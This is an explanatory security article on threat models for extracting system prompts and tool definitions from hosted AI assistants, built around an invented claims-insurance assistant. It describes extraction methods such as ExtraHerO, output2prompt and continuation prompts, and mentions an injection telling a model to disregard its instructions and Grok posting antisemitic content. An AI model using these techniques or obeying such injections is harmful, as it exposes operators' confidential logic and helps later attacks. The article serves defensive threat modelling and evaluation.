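# Threat models for prompt and tool-definition extraction by ordinary authenticated users

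## Hidden instructions, tool definitions and the purpose of a threat model

A hosted AI assistant is a language model that a company (the operator) offers to its customers through a website or an app. The operator gives the model text before a customer types anything. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions, such as what the assistant is for and when it should pass a case to a person. Tool definitions describe the functions that the model can call, such as a database lookup. Some assistants also load skills, which are packages of instructions, reference files and scripts for one kind of task. All of this text makes up the assistant's hidden context, which customers don't see.

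Extraction means recovering hidden context, word for word or in substance, through the assistant's own answers, so it requires no break-in. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own instructions) vulnerable to system prompt extraction. The OWASP GenAI Security Project includes hidden context exposure in its 2026 list of the top ten security risks for applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

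A threat model is a written statement of what the operator wants to protect, from whom, and on what assumptions. The attacker here is an ordinary user who has a valid account and can only talk to the assistant, without administrative, debugging or configuration-reading tools.

### An invented example

Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant. Its 900-word system prompt includes a rule that automatically approves claims below a set amount. The model has six tools. Four are for customers, and they find a policy, open a claim, attach a document and report a claim's status. The other two are for staff, and they override the decision on a claim and read the audit log. These two are privileged tools, meaning tools that act with staff authority or expose the service's own records. The insurer's server checks the account behind every tool call and blocks customers from using the staff tools, but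 the definitions of all six tools are in every customer's context.

### How a request becomes one sequence

A customer of this insurer asks why her claim is still open. Several things happen before the model produces a word of its answer.

1. The insurer's server fetches the system prompt and the six tool definitions, then adds the earlier messages of the conversation and the new question. It repeats this for every message, because the model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes the same routine in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which re-sends the system prompt, all earlier messages and tool results, and the new message on each turn.

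2. The model provider serialises the tool definitions, that is, turns them from structured data into text. In the template that Anthropic's *Define tools* prints, a line announcing the tools comes first, then formatting instructions, then the definitions, and only then the operator's own system prompt. OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise explains that functions go into the system message, and that the operator pays for them as input.

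3. If the insurer had packaged its procedure for water damage as a skill, that text would arrive in stages. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the system prompt carries only each skill's name and description from the start. The model reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and opens further files if it needs them.

4. Software joins all the parts and converts them into tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which a model computes. The guide that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models shows a complete input of this kind. It runs from general settings through the operator's instructions and tools to the user's question and the opening of the reply, in one unbroken string. Special marker tokens show where each message begins and who supplied it.

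5. The model generates its answer token by token from that sequence. If it calls a tool, the server runs the function and appends the result, and the model continues from the longer sequence.

The customer's question and the insurer's approval rule reach the model in the same form. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, point out that no strict architectural boundary separates instructions from tool descriptions within the sequence, and that every part of it influences the output. A model can quote the system prompt in the same way that it can quote a customer's message back to her.

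The markers have some effect. OpenAI's guide ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the model applies this ranking when they conflict. The ranking influences which request the model follows, but it is not an access control, since the model can still read all the text equally. An instruction not to disclose the approval rule is one more passage in that text, and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* attributes successful injection to models not following the hierarchy perfectly. The override tool is better protected because ordinary code on the insurer's server checks the account before anything runs. No comparable check keeps text in the context out of the answer unless the insurer builds one.

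The exposure is also limited because a model cannot quote text that never entered its context. An agent can run a script from a skill without loading the script's code, as Anthropic notes in its account of skills, and some services load a tool's definition only when the model searches for it. However, more text can enter the context during a conversation. When a customer's question triggers the water-damage skill, the skill's instructions enter as part of the conversation, outside the system prompt. An output filter that compares answers only with the stored system prompt would miss an answer that quotes those instructions.

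### The parts of a tool definition

The definition below belongs to the invented insurer and follows the field names in Anthropic's documentation.

```json
{
  "name": "override_claim",
  "description": "Replaces the automatic decision on a claim. Staff only. Use after a supervisor has reviewed the file.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "claim_id": {
        "type": "string",
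        "description": "Claim number, e.g. C-20417"
      },
      "decision": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["approve", "reject"]
      },
      "reason_code": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Code from the supervisors' list"
      }
    },
    "required": ["claim_id", "decision", "reason_code"]
  }
}
```

| Part | Use to the model | What a customer would learn from it |
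|---|---|---|
| `name` | Identifies the function in a call | The insurer can override decisions through this assistant |
| `description` | Explains what the tool does and when to call it | A supervisor's review comes before an override |
| `input_schema` | Sets out the parameters (`properties`), their types and permitted values (`enum`) | An override takes a claim number, a decision and a reason code |
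| `required` | Lists the parameters that a call must contain | No override goes through without a reason code |

Good engineering practice makes a tool definition more informative, close to a page of an internal manual. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each tool, covering when to use it, when not to, and its limitations. An optional field adds sample inputs, which also go into the prompt.

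An operator might send staff definitions to customers out of convenience, but cost is a reason too. Providers charge less for the opening part of a request if they have processed identical text shortly before. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* puts tool definitions at the very front of that reusable text, so a change to any of them forces the service to process the entire request again. One list for everybody lets all requests share the same opening. OpenAI offers a setting for this situation: the developer passes the full list every time and names the subset that the model may call. With that setting the model loses permission to call a tool while its definition stays in the context, which is the position of the insurer's two staff tools. (Removing them from customers' requests is a matter for the design of the defence.)

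According to MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, an adversary who knows an agent's tools can work out which actions it can carry out and what data it can reach, and can pick the agents most worth attacking. The parent entry, *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, lists opening dashboards or configuration files and asking the agent as ways to learn this. An ordinary user can only ask the agent.

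Tool text can also leak separately from the system prompt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it published most of their system prompts but left out the tool prompts. The tool prompts leaked, and Willison (2025), a blogger on software and language models, read them alongside the official release. An inventory of hidden context therefore needs to list each kind of text separately, because the operator may be willing to publish one but not another.

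### Extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaking

Writers on security often confuse prompt injection, jailbreaking and extraction, which affects what a test can show. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines them by the attacker's objective. Prompt injection tries to override the application's instructions, jailbreaking tries to get around behavioural or safety restrictions, and extraction tries to obtain the hidden instructions themselves. At the insurer, a customer who attaches a repair invoice containing a command to mark the claim as approved is attempting an injection. One who coaxes the model into explaining how to stage a car accident, which its safety training is meant to prevent, is jailbreaking it. One who learns the automatic approval amount from the model has carried out an extraction.

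Other sources define these terms differently. Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, complained that people were using it for jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two by mechanism. Injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. According to the programming tutorial site Real Python, OWASP's 2025 entry on injection nevertheless counted jailbreaking as a form of it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* treats prompt leakage as an outcome of injection.

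That last classification is too narrow for the ordinary user. The same paper formally defines a successful injection as one in which the model completes the attacker's task, t_i, in place of its original task, t_o. Suppose the insurer's customer politely asks why her neighbour's small claim was approved within a minute. Explaining claims to customers is the assistant's original task, so if the model answers by stating the approval amount, it discloses the rule while completing t_o, with no t_i present. A detector that looks for attempts to override instructions would find little to flag in this exchange.

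Nayan and colleagues say that injection and jailbreak techniques can help with extraction, but that success on one objective does not establish success on another. The same holds for defences. If the insurer buys a filter with excellent results against injection, those results are some evidence that it will catch commands hidden in invoices, but little evidence that it will stop curious policyholders from extracting the prompt or tool definitions.

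### What a threat model contains

Authors divide threat models in different ways. Dai and colleagues use three headings: the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Nayan and colleagues also state what their defence relies on and what they leave out. Their defence, AdvGuard, checks each user message before the model receives it and blocks messages that look like part of an extraction attempt. Six parts cover what a reader needs to judge a claim about such a system.

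| Part | What it states | AdvGuard's threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The text or facts to protect | A system prompt with confidential instructions, policies or proprietary logic |
| Attacker's goal | What the attacker wants to obtain | All or part of that prompt, from the model's written answers |
| Capabilities | What the attacker can do, see and know | Any messages at any time, many per session, mixed with harmless ones and adapted to earlier answers and refusals; no access to the model's internals |
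| Trusted components | What must work correctly for the claim to hold | The gateway, the assignment of messages to sessions, AdvGuard itself, the blocking mechanism, the storage and delivery of the prompt |
| Exclusions | Attacks about which the claim is silent | Compromised infrastructure, side channels, cooperation between accounts, attacks that arrive only through documents or tools |
| Success criterion | The result that counts as a leak | Direct overlap with the prompt, or an approximate reconstruction, from one answer or several |

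Nayan and colleagues do not include the target model among the trusted components. They assume that it may leak the prompt. The insurer would be wise to assume the same, given how its requests are put together.

Without these entries, the claim "the prompt is protected" has no definite meaning, because each entry can reverse the verdict. AdvGuard's developers, for example, placed it in front of several models and ran two automated attacks that adjust their queries to the responses. Leakage fell to between 0.00 and 0.01 by exact match, and to between 0.01 and 0.09 by substring match. These figures would not support an insurer's claim that its prompt is protected against two customers who pool their answers, because that case falls under the exclusions. Both measures also depend on matching text, so they could miss a paraphrase of the approval rule. Nayan and colleagues write that reducing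 measured leakage does not establish formal confidentiality.

Changing the attacker changes the claim even more. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), the user is harmless and the attacker writes the retrieved documents and tool outputs that the model reads. The attacker wins if the model reveals a planted secret, emits a particular token or selects a forbidden action. A defence could pass all of those tests without being tested against a customer who tries to extract hidden instructions by asking questions. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) is much closer to the insurer's case. Its attacker can send any prompt and read the answers but cannot alter the system instructions, reach the server's memory or intercept tool outputs. Revealing even fragments from which someone could reconstruct protected content counts as a violation.

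The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. The attacker in *Just Ask* (2026) uses an ordinary chat interface, within practical limits on rate and cost, and knows nothing about the defences in place. AdvGuard's attacker can learn from each refusal. A defence that works against someone who starts out knowing nothing about it may fail against a customer who has spent a week finding out which questions the assistant refuses.

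The entries also let an operator accept a risk openly. OpenClaw, an AI agent project, publishes a threat model that lists, under *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, the discovery of tools by asking the agent. It records no specific mitigation and rates the remaining risk as low. That may be right for OpenClaw but wrong for an insurer whose tool list describes how staff reverse decisions. Whether the hidden instructions or tool definitions should be secret at all is a separate decision that comes before any defence.

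A usable security claim for the claims assistant would be roughly that, if the gateway and the output filter work as designed, a customer who has one account, may send a stated number of messages a day and sees only the final answers does not learn the approval amount or the parameters of `override_claim`, verbatim or in paraphrase. A single transcript could disprove this, whereas the insurer could defend "the prompt is protected" against any transcript by replying that it had not meant that kind of attack.

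## Deciding what needs protection and what counts as a leak

The insurer's claim lists two things that a customer should not learn: the automatic approval amount and the parameters of `override_claim`. It leaves out most of the 900-word prompt. To keep the list this short, an operator has to ask what a customer could do with each piece of hidden context, and whether a measure other than secrecy would remove the harm.

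### Sorting hidden text by harm

Credentials are the easiest case because they don't belong in the prompt at all, so a threat model shouldn't list them among the texts to hide. A password or access key does harm as soon as an outsider reads it, and the model never needs it, because the server can add it when a tool runs. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the previous edition of its top ten list, advises keeping credentials and connection strings out of the prompt. If the insurer found its database password in a tool description, it should delete the password and issue a new one, since the old one has been in every customer's context.

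Rules about who may do what need enforcement more than secrecy. OWASP describes a bank chatbot whose prompt states limits of $5,000 a day on transactions and $10,000 on loans, and warns that attackers who learn these limits could exceed them. That would work only if the bank relied on the model to apply the limits. If the bank's own systems reject a transaction of $5,001, a customer who reads the prompt learns roughly what she could have read in the terms and conditions. Similarly, the insurer can disclose its rule that only staff may override a decision, because its server checks the account.

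The approval amount is harder to deal with, because disclosing it would do harm even if the server enforced it perfectly. A dishonest customer who knew the amount could keep invented claims just below it and avoid human review. Moving the amount out of the prompt and onto the server would help. The server could then compare each claim with the amount and tell the model only "approved" or "sent for review". Customers might still estimate the amount by comparing the outcomes of their claims, but no prompt defence can hide those outcomes. Until the insurer makes that change, the approval rule is the most sensitive sentence in the prompt.

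Commercial know-how is harder to move to the server. Suppose experienced adjusters spent months writing the water-damage skill. The model needs the text to do its work, and a competitor who obtained it would save those months. Apart from contracts and copyright, secrecy is the insurer's only protection. The loss also grows with the amount leaked, since even half of the skill is worth something to a competitor, unlike half of a password, which is usually worthless.

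The wording of guardrails, the instructions on what to refuse, matters less than operators tend to think. MITRE's *System Prompt*, another ATLAS entry, lists bypassing guardrails as one reason adversaries look for system instructions. OWASP describes an attacker who extracts a list of prohibitions and then writes an injection to defeat them. However, OWASP also expects attackers to work out many of the restrictions by using the application and watching how it responds. Reading the exact wording saves them time, but a refusal that fails once a customer has read the instruction behind it was already weak.

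Tool definitions are mainly useful for reconnaissance, as MITRE describes. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from the security training company SecureFlag, describes an attacker who extracts only the tool schemas. The attacker has no credential and has broken no rule, but now has real tool names and parameters to target in later injections. SecureFlag recommends exposing only the tools each task needs and keeping authorisation requirements and role hints out of the descriptions. The `override_claim` description contains both, in "Staff only" and the mention of a supervisor. A customer can't call the tool, but she could phone the claims department, pose as a colleague and ask for an override using the right terms.

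The sorting gives the insurer the following decisions.

| Hidden text | What a customer could do with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Database password, if anyone left one there | Read the database | Delete it and issue a new one |
| Rule that only staff may override decisions | Very little, because the server checks the account | Accept disclosure |
| Automatic approval amount | Keep false claims below it | Protect it now, move it to the server |
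| Water-damage skill | Copy it or sell it | Protect it, tolerate small fragments |
| Instructions on what to refuse | Save some time in probing | Accept disclosure, test the refusals against someone who knows them |
| Definitions of the four customer tools | Learn what the assistant visibly does | Accept disclosure |
| Definitions of the two staff tools | Prepare an injection or impersonate staff | Protect them now, remove them from customers' requests |

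### Whether a prompt should be secret at all

Some security specialists would object to the word "protect" anywhere in that table. OWASP wrote in 2025 that "the system prompt should not be considered a secret", and that operators should not use it as a security control. On this view, disclosure only reveals a fault that was already there, such as a stored credential or a permission check left to the model. The same entry also mentions internal decision-making processes that should stay confidential. The two statements are compatible if the confidential process belongs outside the prompt. Moving it out is the right answer for the approval amount but doesn't help much with the skill.

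On August 3, OWASP (2026) published its new list, which replaced the old entry with "Hidden Context Exposure". According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security software vendor, the new entry also covers tool schemas, retrieved policy text and developer instructions. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to design on the assumption that "hidden context is discoverable" and to treat none of it as secret. OWASP now describes exposure as amplifying other risks. For example, a leaked schema makes it easier to abuse an agent that has too many permissions. Severity ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the disclosure leads to. SC Media adds that authorisation and policy enforcement should not rely on hidden context alone. In November 2026, DeepStrike, a security testing company, found that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries, so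 operators who look up the guidance may be reading the superseded version.

The new entry ranks eighth of ten. That rank is weak evidence about how much damage leaks do because, according to Invicti, three-quarters of the weight came from a vote among practitioners. The remaining quarter came from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Willison (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, argues that operators shouldn't bother protecting prompts. He compares them to the HTML and JavaScript that a website sends to a visitor's browser, which a developer can obscure but a determined visitor can still read. He was commenting on output2prompt, a method that trains a separate model to reconstruct a prompt from answers to normal questions, without trying to trick the assistant. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* similarly reports that a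 model's answers can carry statistical signals about hidden context even when the model never discloses a secret verbatim.

His comparison is good advice for design but overstates the exposure. A browser receives all of the code every time, while a customer receives only what the model writes, which may be partly wrong. The operator therefore has some secrecy to defend, but not enough to base an access rule on.

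Researchers who build extraction attacks often take the opposite view of a prompt's value. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, call system prompts key intellectual property and argue that extraction lets a competitor replicate a sophisticated service at almost no cost, but they don't measure any commercial loss. Their argument is plausible for a company whose product is mostly instructions to a model anyone can rent, but much less plausible for a company that owns the model.

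This may be partly why some model developers publish their prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an indicator in a comparison of AI companies, Anthropic and xAI did so as of November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing about the prompts of their frontier systems. Anthropic has since published the instructions for Claude Opus 5 in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page dated November 9. Willison quotes a statement, apparently from xAI, that the company does not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok, its assistant, to do.

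The published prompts have been incomplete, though. Willison couldn't find a section on ending conversations in the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, so he asked Claude about it. Claude answered that separate blocks for features and tools follow the core prompt, depending on what the session has enabled, and that Anthropic's page doesn't include them. xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts by Grok on a line in the system prompt that Willison could not find in the published history.

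The insurer can build the service as though every customer had read every word of its skill, as OWASP asks, and still try to stop extraction because a copied skill would cost it money. It would be a mistake, though, to count the extraction filter as one of the reasons customers can't override claims. If the insurer offers a bug bounty, it should sort reports the same way and state in the terms that reports of the approval amount qualify but reports of the refusal instructions do not.

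### Four definitions of success

A test also needs a rule for deciding when an attacker has succeeded, and the appropriate rule depends on the text being protected. For a password, the rule is a verbatim match, because a nearly correct password doesn't grant access. The approval amount needs a semantic match, because a reply such as "Anything under seven-fifty goes straight through" reveals the £750 limit without repeating a word of the prompt.

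For the water-damage skill, the relevant standard is functional equivalence, meaning that a copy makes an assistant behave as the original does. The insurer could run, say, 200 old claims through its own assistant and through a copy built on the extracted text, and count how often the two reach the same decision. It should also run the claims through the bare model with no skill. Suppose, for illustration, that the bare model agrees with the insurer's assistant on 150 claims and the copy agrees on 160. The extracted text has then gained a competitor ten more matching decisions. For the staff tools, the insurer cares mostly about whether the extracted definitions help with a further attack, so it would test whether someone who has them succeeds more often at injection or impersonation than someone who doesn't.

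Automated scores don't always track any of these. A common one is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the usual form of the score, as a percentage, is

ROUGE-L = 100 × 2L / (m + n)

Li and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, an instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and generate a summary. They compare it with two supposed extractions. One says that the agent must refuse to do each of these things. The other, written with markup tags, tells the agent to retrieve future appointments from the calendar and produce a short overview.

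A reader can check the scores by hand. The original has 22 words if "user's" counts as two, which is how common scoring software splits it. The refusing version has 28 words and keeps every word of the original in order except "should", so L is 21 and the score is 100 × 42/50, or 84.00. The version with the right meaning also has 22 words if its tags count as words. It shares only six words with the original in the same order, even if "schedule" and "scheduled" count as the same word, so its score is 100 × 12/44, or 27.27. With a leak threshold of 50, an operator would flag the refusing version, which reverses the original's meaning, and miss the version that preserves it.

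BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, has the same fault as counting words. It also ranks the refusing version higher, at 96.72 against 86.53. For a short list of important facts, it is more reliable to have someone answer a question about each fact from the extracted text. A person asked whether the agent reads the calendar would answer no from the refusing version and yes from the other. The insurer can ask "Up to what amount does the company approve claims automatically?" and compare the answer with the true figure.

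### What the ExtraHerO study measured

Li and colleagues developed an extraction method called ExtraHerO and tested it on longer prompts and more restricted output than earlier work had used. They describe what a user sees as

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

where x is the user's message, θ the system prompt and y the visible result. The function f stands for whatever the service does to the model's text before the user sees it. In a simple chatbot f changes nothing. In an agent that operates a phone it may reduce a page of reasoning to one tap on the screen.

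They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity and gave them to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Level | Approximate length in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A role or persona |
| 2 | 250 | A role with either an output format or tools |
| 3 | 500 | A role, a format, tools and multi-step logic |
| 4 | 600 | The same as level 3, with defensive text such as reminders and dummy prompts |
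| 5 | 4,000 or more | Prompts from real services, covering all of these functions |

An older attack based on direct requests recovered less as the level rose, on all five similarity measures. This is mildly encouraging for the insurer, whose prompt and six tools would fall between levels 4 and 5 in length. But length, structure and defensive text increase together in this design, so the insurer can't tell from this result which of them helped, and padding the prompt probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

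In a second experiment, which concerned f, the model wrote its reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separate parts, and a script deleted everything except the final answer. The older attack again did worse, particularly on whole-sentence similarity. Hiding intermediate output therefore gives some protection against this attack, at least in this simulation.

ExtraHerO tries to restore extraction performance with a better procedure. It starts from a blank outline of a typical system prompt, with places for the role, workflow, output format, tools and constraints. One language model questions the assistant, and another compares the answers with the outline and notes what is missing to guide the next question. After drafting the whole prompt, the method works through the draft part by part. It stops when new rounds add hardly any new words.

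Because scores such as ROUGE-L reward filler, Li and colleagues added structural keyword matching (SKM). A language model lists the important terms in the true prompt, including its tool names, parameters, domain concepts and behavioural constraints, and SKM is the percentage of them that reappear in the extraction. They also defined adversarial utility, which measures the value of an extraction for a later attack:

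adversarial utility = success rate with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

The later attack on the chatbot was an injection meant to make it print a specific phrase. It worked 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt. The last column below shows the difference from that rate in percentage points.

| Method | Sentence similarity | SKM | Injection success with the extraction | Adversarial utility |
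|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 49.82 | 16.53 | 54.00 | 40.67 |
| output2prompt | 41.01 | 0.34 | 40.67 | 27.34 |
| PRSA (infers the prompt from the style and content of answers) | 62.57 | 4.79 | 52.67 | 39.34 |
| T-GPS (refines a guessed prompt in repeated rounds) | 58.53 | 10.38 | 70.67 | 57.34 |
| RememberTheStart (has the model continue from a supposed opening) | 60.90 | 19.96 | 66.67 | 53.34 |
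| ExtraHerO | 75.07 | 30.89 | 76.67 | 63.34 |

ExtraHerO has the best result in every column, but an SKM of 30.89 means it missed more than two-thirds of the important terms on average. The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 29.94. Sentence similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. PRSA reached 62.57 while recovering under 5% of the keywords, so a text that merely discusses the right subject can apparently score about 60. The method that reinforced Willison's opinion, output2prompt, recovered almost none of the keywords here.

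The adversarial utility figures probably overstate the value of extraction. The injection without an extracted prompt was a blunt command to disregard the model's instructions, while the injection with one was a request to repeat the phrase as an acknowledgement of the text that followed. That gentler request might have worked better with any text attached. The output2prompt row supports this suspicion, since an extraction with an SKM of 0.34 still added 27 points. A fair comparison would keep the wording the same and replace the extracted prompt with an invented one of similar length. The insurer should run this comparison before concluding that knowledge of its staff tools makes injections more successful.

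To test functionality, Li and colleagues asked ten general questions of assistants running the true and the extracted prompts, then compared the answers. On this measure, ExtraHerO beat the other methods by an average of only 2.3%. The questions covered topics such as the assistant's role and its approach to a task, so similar answers would not show that a copy of a claims assistant handles a burst pipe correctly.

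The study also covered six agents that operate graphical interfaces. Here the differences between methods were much larger.

| Agent | Platform | ExtraHerO, sentence similarity | ExtraHerO, SKM | Best SKM of any other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82.49 | 76.92 | 0.00 |
| AppAgent | Phone | 82.50 | 33.33 | 6.67 |
| BrowserUse | Web | 86.19 | 26.67 | 26.67 |
| SeeAct | Web | 77.98 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
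| Agent-S | PC | 86.80 | 34.62 | 8.70 |
| UFO | PC | 79.32 | 17.07 | 3.33 |

Sentence similarity hardly separates these cases. The extraction recovered three-quarters of MobileAgent's keywords and one in twenty-five of SeeAct's, yet their similarity scores are less than five points apart. Li and colleagues attribute SeeAct's low SKM to its very long tool descriptions, which the extraction condensed. If a condensed version describes what each tool does, there could be a real leak despite a low SKM.

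The later attack on the agents was meant to make them abandon their task. The extracted prompt supplied the specific action that would end the task, and the attack's wording otherwise stayed nearly the same, so this comparison is cleaner than the one on the chatbot. ExtraHerO's extractions made the attack more effective on most of the agents but less effective on BrowserUse.

These agent results don't transfer directly to the insurer's customers. Li and colleagues placed their questions as visible text on malicious web pages, and the agents typed their answers into a field on the page. Whenever an agent refused or ended the task, the attacker started a new session. A customer using a chat window doesn't control such a page, and she can read written answers, whereas someone attacking a graphical agent would normally see only its clicks.

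The researchers also added an instruction to the chatbot's prompt not to reveal its contents. ExtraHerO's SKM then fell from 49.90 to 14.60, while its sentence similarity fell only from 81.41 to 72.64. The instruction did help, because SKM is the better measure of whether tool names leaked, but an operator who looked only at sentence similarity would call it nearly useless. None of the attacks had been designed to get past a defence, however, and an attacker who adapted to the instruction might recover part of the difference.

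### Scoring a recovered tool definition

Because a tool definition has separate fields, a leak of one can be scored more exactly than a leak of prose. The method and numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a customer's questions to the claims assistant produce this account of its override tool: The tool is called `override_decision`, and it changes the automatic decision on a claim after a supervisor's review, with a manager's countersignature. It takes `claim_id`, `decision`, `reason` and `supervisor_id`, all required except `reason`. The `decision` can be `approve`, `reject` or `refer`.

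The insurer divides its real definition into 12 items and marks each one as recovered word for word, recovered in meaning, or missed. It counts invented items separately. It leaves out the notes on individual parameters. It also leaves out the data types, since almost anyone would guess that a claim number is a string.

| Field | True items | Recovered word for word | Recovered at least in meaning | Invented |
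|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Description | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 (countersignature) |
| Parameter names | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 (`supervisor_id`) |
| Permitted decisions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 (`refer`) |
| Required parameters | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 (`supervisor_id`) |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The customer recovered 6 of the 12 true items by exact wording (50% recall) and 10 of the 12 by meaning (83% recall). Of her 14 statements, 10 are true (71% precision).

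The six exact matches reveal the least, because anyone told that an insurer has a tool for overriding decisions could guess that it needs `claim_id` and `decision`, and that the choices are `approve` and `reject`. She could hardly have known the other four items: that customers' assistants have such a tool at all, that it reverses automatic decisions, that a supervisor reviews the file first, and that the tool has a parameter for a reason. A filter or score that looks only for exact strings would detect the guessable items but miss these four. To correct for this, the insurer can ask someone who has never used the assistant to guess the definition, then subtract the items that person gets right.

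The insurer promised that customers would not learn the parameters of `override_claim`, verbatim or in paraphrase. This customer has all three, so the defence failed regardless of the total, even if she got every other field wrong.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model asked for its instructions can write a convincing set even if it isn't copying anything, because system prompts resemble one another. A role, a list of duties and some remarks about privacy would fit thousands of them. Extractions therefore often mix real and invented text.

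In one example from Li and colleagues, a mixture of recovered and invented instructions had an SKM of 100.00. The true prompt, for a warehouse stock-control bot, gives it three functions and a rule about what to do when fewer than ten units remain. ExtraHerO recovered the functions and the rule, but its version also tells the bot to consider eight matters that are not in the original, including seasonality, supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. Because SKM measures only recall, inventions don't lower the score, and a long enough list of plausible terms would raise it by luck.

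ExtraHerO checks for invented text during the attack. It restarts when the draft keeps gaining many new words but the notes on what is missing have stopped changing. Li and colleagues interpret this pattern as false progress in which the model is probably making things up. The eight extra duties in the warehouse example suggest that the check misses some invented text.

An operator can verify extracted text by comparing it with the original, and should report precision as well as recall. Someone without the original has to rely on indirect evidence. Repeating the extraction in new conversations helps, because copied details tend to stay the same while invented ones change. But a model may also produce the same stock phrases every time, so a better test is to compare the results with those from the same model running without the hidden prompt. If £750 appears as the approval limit in nine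 out of ten conversations with the claims assistant and in none out of ten with the bare model, the number almost certainly comes from the insurer's text. A sentence about being helpful and professional would probably appear in both.

Unusual details are also stronger evidence of a leak than predictable ones. A model could plausibly guess a parameter name like `reason_code`, so that match is only mild evidence, but the exact sample claim number C-20417 would be very hard to explain as a guess. Operators can use this in a test by planting a random string that no model would produce by chance.

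Published prompts are another point of comparison, but Willison's examples show their limits. Text missing from Anthropic's page may be invented or may come from an unpublished tool block. Claude's explanation of those blocks is itself a model's account of its own hidden context, and is credible mainly because the tool prompts that leaked in 2025 were also missing from the official release.

When a customer sends the insurer what she believes is the prompt, its staff can check her text in a minute, but they should be careful with the reply. If they write back that only the paragraph about approvals is accurate, they show her which text is real and which is invented. They would reveal the same thing by paying a bounty for that paragraph. The insurer can avoid this by changing the approval amount before it answers.

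## Specifying the attacker's access, query budget and view of the output

A customer who can send only twenty messages from one account is a much weaker attacker than one who runs a script for a month and watches every tool call. The threat model has to state which attacker the insurer means, and each part of that description should match a fact about the service that its staff can check.

| Choice | What to state | Where to check it |
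|---|---|---|
| Credentials | How many accounts one person can hold, and on which plan | Sign-up rules and price list |
| Tools | Every tool the server will run for the account, and what each can reach | Permission checks, and a direct call to each tool |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the service, the model and the defence | Published documentation, and a decision to assume the rest |
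| Query budget | Messages per conversation, account and period | Limits that the gateway enforces |
| Observation | Final answers, tool activity, or a comparison run | The data that reaches the browser, including what the page doesn't display |
| Other signals | Token probabilities, visible reasoning, refusal messages | Interface settings and the wording of refusals |

### Accounts and plans

The insurer ties each account to a policy, so a second account costs a second policy. A free service that asks only for an email address should assume that one person can open many. Ten accounts with 100 messages a day each amount to 1,000 messages a day, whatever the limit per account. (Accounts that cooperate also raise problems for the defence, which belong with the exclusions.)

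A paid plan can raise the message limit, add tools, or give direct access to the API. The threat model should assume the attacker has the most generous plan that anyone can buy without a review, since a subscription fee is small compared with the months of work that went into the water-damage skill.

A valid login also lets customers change what their own browser sends. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, includes an authenticated user who edits requests with an intercepting proxy, a program between the browser and the server. The insurer keeps the conversation history on its server, so its customers can change only their new message. If the web page sent the whole history each time, a customer could rewrite the assistant's earlier answers and make it appear to have agreed to something. Editing requests needs no administrative access, so the threat model should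 assume that an ordinary user can do it.

### Ordinary tools with privileged effects

The list of tools an attacker can trigger should come from the server's permission checks. The insurer's customers can trigger four tools, although the model's context describes six. Limits that a developer writes into a skill are not a reliable guide either. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Claude Code applies the field that lists a skill's permitted tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read it, so the skill runs with whatever tools the host application grants.

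A tool on the customers' list can still give them privileged access. Suppose the insurer considers adding `read_document` so that the assistant can read the repair invoices customers attach. The tool takes a file path and runs with the server's permissions. If it also accepts the path of the water-damage skill, a customer can have the assistant open the skill. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists an attacker who exploits this kind of mismatch between a tool's declared and actual effects.

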